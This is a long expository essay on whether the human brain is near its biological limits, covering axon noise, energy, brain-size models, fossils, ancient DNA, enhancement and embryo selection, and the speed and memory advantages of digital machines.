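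Cochrane and colleagues worked out what this does to speed. If each unit connects to I others, a signal can reach M units in about log M ÷ log I steps. Each step costs about 2 milliseconds at a synapse, but every added connection makes the brain larger. They compared three imaginary brains, each with 10¹⁵ synapses and with axons that carry signals at 10 metres a second:

| Connections per unit | Steps needed | Width of brain | Time spent at synapses | Time spent in axons |
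|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Every other unit | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The middle row resembles a human brain and is the fastest overall. Cochrane and colleagues concluded that 10,000 connections is just the best compromise for cells that work at these speeds and has no special importance for intelligence. A brain with faster axons or slower synapses would have a different best number.

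The cortex also doesn't have enough energy to use all the connections it already has. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that its energy supply allows an average of less than one impulse per neuron per second in humans, compared with about five in rats, although individual neurons can fire far faster. They estimate that the most efficient arrangement keeps between 1% and 16% of neurons active at any moment. Synapses also save energy by releasing no transmitter for 50% to 90% of the impulses that arrive. More connections would therefore need a bigger energy supply or even less signalling through each one. Karbowski (2007) found in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* that larger brains already use more energy per neuron.

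### Thin axons fire by mistake

Smaller parts would ease all of these problems, since thinner axons take up less space and let neurons sit closer together. But heat makes the ion channels in a neuron's membrane open and shut at random, which limits how thin axons can be. One stray opening barely changes the voltage in a thick axon, but it changes the voltage much more in a thin one, because the current has less membrane to leak out through and a narrower path along the axon.

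Axons this fine are very hard to record from, so Aldo Faisal and Simon Laughlin simulated them channel by channel. In *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (2002), Faisal and Laughlin found that below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), a single open channel can set off an impulse that nothing caused. False impulses then occur more than five times a second. A fuller study with John White in 2005, which the journal summary *Axon size matters* describes, used data from rat and squid axons and found that the false firing rises exponentially as axons get thinner. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* (2014) gives the resulting limit as 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest axons that anatomists have found are about 0.1 micrometres across. (Laughlin gave Scientific American a higher figure, 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, but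 the papers support the lower one.)

Noise disrupts signals even in axons well above this limit. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, sent the same pattern of impulses down a simulated 0.2-micrometre axon 60 times. Fewer than 1% of the impulses failed, but about one false impulse appeared each second, and the timing of the real ones drifted. After 2 millimetres, each impulse carried about 2.6 bits of information, down from 3.5 at the start. Changing the properties of the channels and the membrane by up to 50% either left the problem in place or stopped the axon from working. Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

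Many of the cortex's local axons average about 0.3 micrometres in diameter, so they are not quite at the minimum. Shrinking one to 0.1 micrometres would cut its cross-section to a ninth, but would also slow its signals to a little over half their speed and leave it on the edge of uncontrolled firing. Cell bodies have a similar limit, at a diameter of about 3 micrometres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* (2013) adds that very small compartments have too little room for the mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy) needed to power their impulses.

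Simulations are weaker evidence than recordings, but the underlying physics is well established. Howell, Xu and Cohen (2026), in *Electrophysiology in nanoscale compartments*, modelled tiny membrane-bound spheres and again found that single channels dominate the voltage once a compartment is small enough. Stiffer channels would flicker less, but they would take more energy to open. Adding channels also reduces noise, but according to Laughlin and Sejnowski, doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times as many channels and four times the energy.

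### Where the models put the best size

These costs make a larger brain less efficient, but they don't show at what size it would stop improving. Hofman tried to answer that with measurements from monkeys, apes and humans. As total brain volume V increases from one species to another, the cortex's grey and white matter grow at different rates:

grey matter ∝ V^0.985

white matter ∝ V^1.241

Hofman extended both trends to brains larger than any primate has. Subtracting grey and white matter from the total leaves the space for everything beneath the cortex, including the brainstem and the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and contributes to thought. As the brain grows, this subcortical volume rises to a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres, when the whole brain measures 3,575 cubic centimetres, then shrinks as white matter takes up the space. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, nothing remains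 except cortex, so Hofman treats that size as an absolute limit for this design.

Hofman takes the maximum, rounded to 3,500 cubic centimetres, as the point where processing capacity peaks, and puts modern humans at about two-thirds of it. The two-thirds seems to refer to subcortical volume, because a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres has only 40% of the total volume at the peak. The model doesn't measure processing directly. Hofman infers the peak in processing from volume, on the plausible reasoning that a brain whose subcortical parts are shrinking will be worse at integrating its activity, however many cortical neurons it has.

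The subcortical volume is also uncertain, because it is what remains after subtracting a predicted cortex of about 3,200 cubic centimetres from a total of 3,575. An error of 5% in the cortex would change the remainder by more than 40%. The model also conflicts with another trend that Hofman reports, in which the cerebellum takes up 10 to 15% of brain mass across groups of mammals. In a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres, the cerebellum would fill between 360 and 540, which is roughly all of the subcortical space or more. At least one of these trends would have to change before a primate brain got that big.

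Other methods give similar sizes, which makes the general range more believable than any one figure. Prothero and Sundsten, whose 1984 work Hofman describes, studied the folds of the cortex. Fibres enter and leave each fold through an opening at its base, which the pair called the gyral window. Bigger brains have more folds, but beyond a certain size the folds become so narrow that the total area of these openings starts to fall. They estimated that this happens at 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice the human volume.

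Cochrane and colleagues defined intelligence as how much stored memory a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time. On that measure, the best brain would have about twice the present volume, and humans are 20 to 30% below it. In their closing section, they put humans within 10 to 20% of the maximum, without explaining the difference. They also used some poor inputs, assuming that white matter fills about 90% of the brain, when it fills about a third, and that the brain produces 50 watts. They argued that errors like these matter little because performance hardly changes over a wide range of sizes.

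All three estimates put the best size at two to three times the present volume. Cochrane and colleagues wrote that the human brain is "at, or near" the limits of what neurons allow, and Hofman that we have "nearly reached" them, but their own figures support a weaker claim, since the brain could at least double in volume first. The human lineage has already tripled its brain volume in about 2.5 million years, so reaching the peak would take a smaller proportional increase than that. If humans are 20 to 30% below the best possible performance, a brain twice the size would perform only 25 to 43% better.

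The models also differ in emphasis from Rees's premise about "chemical and metabolic limits". Cochrane and colleagues calculated that heat alone would not stop a brain from growing until it was at least ten times as wide, although the extra blood vessels would start to crowd out neurons well before that. Hofman likewise expected wiring and signal delays to matter before heat or blood supply did.

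### Whether the design has to stay the same

Hofman acknowledged that his peak depends on larger brains keeping the same plan, but brain plans differ greatly between animals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (2013) compared rodents with primates. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons takes up about 45 times the volume. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, and the same increase takes up only about nine times the volume. By Scientific American's figures, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh about 45 kilograms. A biologist who had seen only rodents could have concluded, by reasoning like Hofman's, that a human brain was impossible.

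The growth of white matter also varies between groups of mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) found no single rule relating it to grey matter across these groups. This is limited evidence against Hofman's model, because he used only primates, and *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compared brain scans from 14 primate species, also found white matter growing faster than grey. But it suggests that the trend is specific to a particular lineage rather than a geometric necessity for every brain.

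Whales and elephants have larger brains than humans, and whales once seemed a serious problem for any theory that ties ability to the number of neurons. Earlier studies, which counted cells in small tissue samples, gave the minke whale about 13 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale more than 37 billion. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) instead cut half of a minke whale's brain into blocks, dissolved the cells and counted the nuclei in the resulting liquid. The whole brain weighed 2,684 grams, nearly twice as much as a human's, but its cortex had only 3.2 billion neurons, a fifth of the human number. They concluded that the earlier counts were gross overestimates.

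That result comes from a single animal, though it matches the prediction based on the whale's relatives on land. It puts the minke whale level with elephants, macaques and macaws, which are parrots with brains about the size of a walnut, and below the great apes. One hypothesis is that whales may have evolved large brains to help keep nerve cells working in cold water, rather than for thinking. Still, very large brains can function in whales. A sperm whale's brain weighs almost 8 kilograms, close to the size at which the brain of Hofman's primate would have no room for anything but cortex.

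According to the *NSF Workshop Report* (2025), a review of research on animal behaviour, crows match some primates on cognitive tests despite having much smaller brains. Where mammals have a layered cortex, birds have neurons grouped in dense clusters, which keeps connections short. If a primate-sized brain could pack neurons as tightly as a bird's does, the peak in Hofman's model would no longer apply. Nobody knows whether that density would be possible in a brain a hundred times larger, where long-distance wiring would take up far more of the space.

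Comparisons of human and rodent neurons suggest that neurons have kept evolving in our own lineage. *Of mice and men* (2025) found that human dendrites differ in shape from mouse dendrites, rather than being enlarged versions of them, and that this shape makes human networks more highly connected. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cells that keep the timing of cortical activity precise. These cells are larger in humans, which should make them react more slowly, but they compensate with simpler dendrites and more myelin. About 60 to 80% of them have myelin on their axons, compared with 25 to 40% in mice.

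These changes are evidence against a fixed design, but they don't show that improvement is unlimited. Signals travel fastest when the bare axon makes up about 60% of the total width of the fibre, and in these human cells it already makes up 60 to 70%. Thicker myelin would therefore speed up signals very little.

All of this assumes that brain size and neuron numbers predict ability well, and the evidence within species is mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) reports that results from guppies bred for bigger brains support the idea, while results from laboratory mice do not. In humans, indirect measures of neuron number are moderately related to ability, but the relationship differs markedly between men and women. Layout probably matters too. Scientific American describes a 2009 brain-scanning study in which people with shorter routes between brain areas tended to have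 higher IQs, and another study, of only 29 people, in which faster communication was associated with better working memory. People can therefore differ in ability without differing much in brain size, and selection might still produce improvements that a model based on volume would not capture.

A redesigned brain would still have to use ion channels that flicker and axons that need to be thick to be fast. Those limits apply to any brain that works by sending impulses, including one grown in a tank, whereas the 3,500-cubic-centimetre peak applies only to an enlarged primate brain. Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubted there was a hard limit like the speed of light and thought "a law of diminishing returns" more likely. Diminishing returns would support Rees's argument nearly as well as a hard limit, because brains that gained less and less from each improvement would still fall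 behind machines whose gains did not shrink.

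## What fossils, genes and enhancement show about a human ceiling

The wiring models allow for a primate brain about twice the size of ours, yet human brains stopped growing long before reaching that size. Whether humans are close to a limit, as Rees suggests they may be, depends on why that growth stopped. Bigger brains may have worked no better, or they may have required too much food or caused too many deaths at birth, both of which people can change.

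### When brains stopped growing

*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo*, a 2026 study of brain and body size, collected average brain volumes for 16 fossil species. Some of them show how fast the human lineage changed:

| Species | Average age of the fossils (years) | Average brain volume (cm³) | Volumes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 2.48 million | 465 | 7 |
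| *Homo habilis* | 1.82 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* | 960,000 | 949 | 29 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 390,000 | 417 | 1 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 290,000 | 1,282 | 9 |
| *Homo naledi* | 270,000 | 545 | 3 |
| Neanderthals | 80,000 | 1,410 | 21 |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossil) | 40,000 | 1,469 | 71 |

The threefold increase did not happen in every branch of the family. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's but still made stone tools.

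Researchers disagree about when the growth ended. Jeffrey Stibel analysed about 800 skull measurements and found that growth slowed about 300,000 years ago and that brains peaked about 100,000 years ago, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) describes in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, concluded that growth continued until about 10,000 years ago. Both grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, so neither can date the end precisely. Researchers also disagree about whether brains have since shrunk. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that they shrank about 3,000 years ago. A team at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, re-examined the same data and found no change in 30,000 years, and probably none in 300,000.

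Gingerich's results are a good reason not to treat this plateau as a ceiling. He found an earlier plateau, from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago, after which brains started growing again. Anyone measuring skulls towards the end of that period might have concluded that brains could get no bigger than about 950 cubic centimetres. The present plateau is shorter, even on the longest estimate.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, compared the volumes of 285 skulls with estimates of body mass. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates and family trees. Relative to body size, brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species, including ours. You wouldn't expect growth to speed up if brain size were nearing a limit.

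Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, reached a different conclusion. They tested how well six models of evolution fit the shapes of 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones. The main change in the lineage leading to us was a taller and broader braincase. Random drift received 96% of the statistical support for explaining this change, and steady selection less than 4%. A model of stasis best fit the overall size of the braincase. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they could have missed short bursts of selection, because the method penalises complicated models and the fossils provide only a few steps in each lineage. They suggest that brains grew when something, such as more meat or cooked food, relaxed the constraints on them. In the University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), Harvati recommends studying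 the conditions in which populations escaped their constraints.

A third possibility is that selection was never mainly for intelligence. In a 2025 model by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, summarised by the Austrian research institute KLI, large brains evolve as a by-product of selection for reproductive capacity. The researchers caution that nobody has yet properly compared the model with ones that include selection for cognition. If the model is right, the end of brain growth is very weak evidence about whether more intelligence was possible or useful.

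### Food, climate and childbirth

A human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* found that, across species, a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. Each neuron needs about six billionths of a kilocalorie a day, so the human brain's 86 billion neurons need a little over 500 kilocalories a day.

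In the 2012 paper *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that great apes cannot sustain both a large body and a large brain, because raw food yields few calories and they have limited time to eat. According to Popular Science's *Eating Cooked Food Made Us Human*, they calculated that people on a raw diet would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. They proposed that *Homo erectus* escaped this limit by cooking.

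Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, objected that this calculation relied on feeding data from primates that eat mostly plants. Their own version balances the calories an animal gathers against the calories it uses:

H × Q = 103 × M^0.75 + N × 6 × 10⁻⁹

Here H is the hours of foraging each day, Q the kilocalories gathered per hour, M the mass of the body without the brain in kilograms, and N the number of neurons. A 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons needs about 3,000 kilocalories a day, which takes twelve hours to gather at 250 kilocalories an hour and six at 500. At the higher rate, doubling the number of neurons would add one hour of foraging a day, so the quality of the food matters much more than the number of neurons.

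Cornélio and colleagues also pointed out that the earliest clear evidence of controlled fire is about 790,000 years old, by which time brains had already doubled in size. In their experiments, mice gained no more energy from cooked meat than from raw. Fire may still have helped later. *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* reports that brain volumes rose after 400,000 years ago, around when hearths became widespread in colder regions. Cooking could explain the increase, but so could warmth or a longer working day. National Geographic noted that meat and fat might account for bigger brains without cooking.

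A shortage of food very probably slowed the growth of brains, but none of this shows that it ended that growth. A large sandwich contains about 500 kilocalories, so food no longer limits most people's brains.

Stibel's explanation combines energy with climate. In the last 100,000 years, brains were larger in cold periods and smaller in warm ones, perhaps because a large brain produces heat that is harder to lose in warm conditions. He suggests that large brains put some groups at risk of extinction, while others survived by moving mental work into tools, language and shared culture. The link with climate is plausible, but the evidence for the extinction risk is weak. Only 99 of Stibel's skulls came from species other than our own, and Neanderthals died out even though their brains were nearly the same size as those of the humans who survived. His point about culture is more useful here, because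 it means that human abilities could keep growing after brains stopped growing.

The other well-known constraint is birth. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and anthropologists have long argued that upright walking kept the pelvis narrow. They call this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. Critics doubt it, partly because small studies found that women with wider hips used no more energy when they walked. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, reply that reanalyses of two such studies found a weak effect, and that a wide birth canal has other drawbacks, such as a higher risk of pelvic organ prolapse. This risk rises gradually with the canal's width, whereas a canal slightly too narrow can kill both mother and child. In their model, selection produces an average width that still leaves a few women with too little room.

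A rival theory holds that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply, and puts her maximum at about 2.1 times her normal resting rate. That figure came from a study of 12 women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies covering 303 women, and the average exceeded the supposed maximum in a third of the studies. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh about 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks for its mother to reach that maximum. The mother's energy supply is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on the length of pregnancy.

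The pelvis is the better supported of these two limits, but it restricts newborn brain size directly and adult brain size only indirectly. At birth a human brain is 28% of the size of the mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates, so most of its growth comes later. Caesarean sections have also weakened this limit wherever women can get them safely.

### Why improvements come with costs

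Natural selection has shaped attention, memory and brain chemistry as well as brain size, which is a general reason to doubt that people can easily be made smarter. If a small chemical change improved memory without any drawback, it should have spread through the population long ago.

Attention is a good example. Someone who gives up on a task too soon gets little done, while someone who persists too long misses better uses of the time. If t is the time spent on each task, T the time needed to switch, and F(t) the benefit gained from the task so far, then:

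average benefit per second = F(t) ÷ (t + T)

Suppose switching tasks takes 5 seconds and the benefit of staying on a task levels off quickly, following F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), with t in seconds. The best time to spend on each task is about 3 seconds. Staying for 10 seconds lowers the average benefit per second by more than a third, and leaving after 1 second lowers it by more than a quarter. Performance therefore rises and then falls as persistence increases, so a drug that makes people persist longer will help those who are easily distracted and may harm those who already concentrate well.

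Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only in volunteers with lower IQs. Farah, Haimm and colleagues (2009) gave people amphetamine and asked them to find a word that links three others. The drug helped those who normally did badly and impaired those who normally did well.

Improving one ability can also damage another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who struggled to recognise faces because he noticed every change of expression. People with a large working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. If selection has already found the best balance between two abilities, and each has diminishing returns, raising one at the other's expense must do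 more harm than good.

This argument has force only where selection has found the best balance for what people now want. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg test this by asking why evolution has not already produced any given enhancement, and they accept three kinds of answer.

Conditions may have changed since the human brain evolved. Extra neurons that would have been a burden during a famine are easy to feed in a country with supermarkets, and a baby's large head is less dangerous near a good hospital. We may also want abilities, such as proving theorems, that selection does not favor because they don't lead to more surviving descendants. Finally, evolution may have been unable to reach an improvement to the brain, either because an intermediate step would not survive on its own or because the improvement needs materials that cells cannot make.

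Food and childbirth easily pass the test as reasons why a larger brain would be worth having now. Stimulants do much worse. Concentration is probably more useful in an office than it was on the savannah, but the trials used modern tasks and still found no benefit for the most able volunteers. Passing the test removes one reason to think an enhancement can't work, but it doesn't prove that it will.

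### What ancient DNA adds

Ancient DNA might show whether selection kept changing the brain after its volume levelled off, which skulls cannot. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. To separate selection from migration and chance, they tested whether the date when people lived helped predict how common each of 9.7 million genetic variants was, after allowing for how closely everyone was related. They found strong evidence of selection in 479 regions of the genome.

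They also studied polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many variants. Over 10,000 years, the average score for body fat fell by about 1.0 standard deviation and the score for schizophrenia by 0.7. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.7, the score for years of schooling by 0.6 and the score for household income by 1.1. Most of the rise in these three scores happened more than 2,000 years ago.

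A一change in a score does not show directly how much the trait changed. If a score accounts for 5% of the differences in test results today, its correlation with them is 0.22. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then predicts a rise of 0.16 standard deviations in test results, or about 2.5 IQ points. The real change could have been larger, because variants that the score misses may have shifted too. It could also have been entirely different. Akbari and colleagues warn that researchers measured these effects in industrial societies, and that it is unclear how they relate to whatever was adaptive in the past. For most of the period nobody went to school or took a test. Many of the variants that predict more schooling also predict less body fat, so selection may have acted on metabolism instead.

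The individual variants under the strongest selection, however, were several times more likely than comparable variants to affect blood and immune traits, but Akbari and colleagues detected no such enrichment for mental or behavioural traits. They suggest that thousands of variants affect the brain, each so slightly that selection on any one of them is too weak to detect. Variants with weaker effects supported this explanation, and the signals for cognitive scores disappeared only after they removed hundreds of regions of the genome. The score for schooling also rose when they used effects from a separate East Asian dataset, which makes hidden differences in ancestry an unlikely cause. Comparisons within families pointed the same way but gave much weaker evidence.

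The genetic score for brain volume showed no sign of selection, which fits the plateau in the fossils. If the cognitive signals do reflect something about thinking, selection was still changing brains without making them bigger. Selection can also reverse direction, as in Iceland, where it has lowered the score for schooling over the past century. It does not always favor the traits people value.

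### Adding up 10,000 variants

Selection had plenty of genetic variation left to work with, and the physicist Stephen Hsu has tried to calculate how far it could go. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability. Suppose that each has a better and a worse version, that both are equally common, and that all have the same effect. The average person then has 5,000 of the better versions. As with coin tosses, the standard deviation is:

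√(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

Someone with all 10,000 variants would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations. Hsu got the same answer using rounder figures, with 100 variants to a standard deviation. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so this person would be 1,500 points above the average of 100. Hsu put the figure at more than 1,000 and said it was unclear whether IQ has any meaning in that range.

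The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each variant adds the same amount no matter how many others a person has. Researchers estimate these effects from ordinary people, nearly all of whom are within three or four standard deviations of the average. Even the luckiest of eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above it.

The same reasoning fails for height, which also depends on thousands of small effects that add up neatly among ordinary people. The standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres, so a person with every height-increasing variant would be 100 standard deviations, or 7 metres, taller than average. That is about five times normal height. The person would weigh 125 times as much, but their bones would have only 25 times the cross-sectional area, so each square centimetre of bone would carry five times the load. Brains have similar problems.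 If a hundred variants each thicken the myelin around axons, the first few may speed up signals, but the rest would only take up space.

Hsu's best evidence is from farming. Breeders have changed some plants and animals by as much as 30 standard deviations, and broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. This shows that adding up genetic effects can work far outside the natural range. But 30 standard deviations is far short of 100, and fast-growing chickens suffer from leg and heart problems. Breeders can also see in each generation which animals stay healthy enough to breed, a check that someone who edited 10,000 variants at once would not have.

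These objections don't rule out a more modest version of Hsu's claim. A person ten standard deviations above average, a tenth of Hsu's total, would probably be more able than anyone who has ever lived. Nobody knows whether genetic effects keep adding up that far, but if they do, the variation needed to produce such a person already exists. The evolved brain would then be well short of what living neurons can do.

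### Choosing among embryos

Nobody can safely make thousands of edits to an embryo, but clinics can already test several embryos and implant the one with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is:

gain in IQ points = 15 × √(R² ÷ 2) × m

R² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. It is halved because siblings vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a group is above the group's average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred, so each extra embryo helps less.

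Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise expected IQ by about 3.7 points (15 × 0.158 × 1.54) if the score predicts 5% of the differences in IQ. With five embryos, the gain would be about 2.8 points. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time, but said the result for any one child is very uncertain. In the large families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

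Hsu expected a gain of 15 points or more from about ten embryos. By this formula, that would require a score that predicts 84% of the differences in IQ between people, which is more than most estimates of the total genetic contribution. Companies also promise more than Karavani and colleagues found. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling clients to expect a gain of more than six IQ points. A six-point gain from ten embryos would require a score that predicts about 13% of the differences. Such a score is possible, but the six-point figure comes from the company, and nobody can check it against adults because the children are still very young.

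The formula also leaves out several complications. Some embryos fail to implant, which reduces the choice. Part of a score's apparent accuracy comes from the homes parents provide, which doesn't help in choosing between their embryos. Variants that raise one trait can affect others, including the risk of disease. Selection over several generations would produce larger gains, but each generation takes decades. For now, embryo selection moves a child a fraction of a standard deviation within the normal human range, so it cannot test whether there is a ceiling above that range.

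### Implants and lab-grown tissue

Brain implants have so far restored lost abilities but not improved normal ones. In 2023 a team led by Francis Willett reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had used an implant to produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the cortex has 16 billion neurons. Better implants might give people faster access to a computer than a screen does, but the brain would still have to understand the computer's output at its own speed. If the computer did more and more of the thinking, the combined system could become far more capable and exceed the brain's biological limit, but that limit would stay the same.

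Lab-grown neural tissue might raise the human ceiling. Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected about 800,000 living neurons to a simulated game of Pong, and the neurons' play improved within minutes. Brain organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, can form some of the brain's cell types and layers. But without blood vessels, their centres start to die once they are more than a few millimetres across. Supplying them with blood would be a step towards the tank-grown brains described earlier, which would still have the limits of neurons but not those of the body.

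## What digital machines can do that brains cannot

Digital computers allow learned knowledge to be copied or moved to faster hardware. Nobody could do either with brain tissue, even if it were kept alive in a tank, free from the limits of skull size and food intake. Lists of such differences make up much of the case for Rees's claim that machines escape the limits on brains. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, along with human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Chapter 3 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives another list, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Genewein and colleagues name six advantages: input and output speed, processing speed, memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and the sharing of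 what each copy learns. They expect all six to grow as computers become more powerful.

### Input and output

A language model can take in several books within seconds. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how fast people take in and give out information by counting the bits, or yes-or-no choices, that a person settles each second while doing a task. An expert typist manages about two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the rate is:

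2 words × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

Other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (world record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Zheng and Meister put the information rate of human thought and action at about 10 bits a second. By the same measure, a 100,000-word book contains about 500,000 bits, and a person takes three to five hours to read it. A model that reads it in five seconds takes in 100,000 bits a second.

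The human figure covers only what changes the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this includes pressing a different key but not pressing the same key harder. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

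The light-sensitive cone cells in one human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this loss to people thinking about one thing at a time. At a party we can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A computer can read a hundred books at once by running a hundred copies of the same program. Machines also act faster than people. Tournament rules for the video game StarCraft let programs play against humans only if the programs limit their actions to a rate a human can sustain.

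### Why faster switches do not give equally faster thought

Bostrom said that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Some neurons reach a peak of 1,000 impulses a second, which lowers the ratio to two million. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second in the fastest axons and about 200 million metres a second in computers, also two million times as fast.

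We can't tell from these ratios how much faster a machine would think. The brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once, with around 10¹⁴ synapses. A chip has far fewer arithmetic units and uses them over and over. So although its switches are millions of times faster, Nvidia's B200 does 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, only about twice what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain.

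A chatbot that writes 100 words a second on chips running at 2 billion cycles a second would be about 40 times as fast as a lecturer who speaks 160 words a minute, but it would use 20 million cycles for each word. Each word requires arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, and the chatbot normally has to produce one word before it can compute the next.

Adding more chips speeds up only the work that they can share. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show how much this matters:

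speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Here f is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of processors. If 95% of a task can be divided, a million processors finish it only about 20 times as fast as one, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. The same limit applies to a machine scientist that thinks a million times faster than a person but spends 5% of each project waiting for an experiment.

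People often use extra processors to solve a bigger problem in the same time, which avoids much of this limit. Sotala suggested that extra parallel power might work like a larger working memory, so that a mind could weigh more considerations before deciding.

Computers also lose time moving data. Végh and Berki (2022) point out in *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* that signals take time to travel between the parts of any computer, biological or electronic. According to Genewein and colleagues, as models grow, moving numbers between memory, processors and chips can take longer than the arithmetic. Large brains have a similar problem with their wiring.

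Even a small gain in speed is useful. Sotala calculated that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month of thinking time each year.

### Memory

Language models can keep the text of several books in working memory and look up any sentence in it, whereas people can hold only a few items in mind at once. The machines' advantage is less clear in long-term memory. Zheng and Meister estimate that describing the strength of every synapse in a brain would take about 50 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, takes up only 2 terabytes at 16 bits each.

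But people cannot take in information fast enough to fill that space. Someone who learned 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, or under a ten-thousandth of the capacity. A person with twice as many synapses would therefore not necessarily know any more. Today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet, so their advantage in long-term memory comes from how fast they can fill it.

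The 4-gigabyte estimate would be too low if people learn a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister doubt that they do, and cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a narrower range of angles, which amounts to learning only about 2 bits. But the experiment covered only one feature of one sense, so it is weak evidence of how much people absorb when they learn to walk or recognise the sounds of a language.

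### Moving and copying a mind

A digital circuit treats any voltage above a certain level as 1 and any voltage below it as 0, so small differences between chips don't affect the result. The same program can therefore run on any digital computer that is powerful enough. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, called such programs immortal because their knowledge survives when the hardware fails. He called computation mortal when it depends on the peculiarities of one device, as it does in a brain. He noted that a mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by having another one imitate its outputs, which he described as "a slow and painful process".

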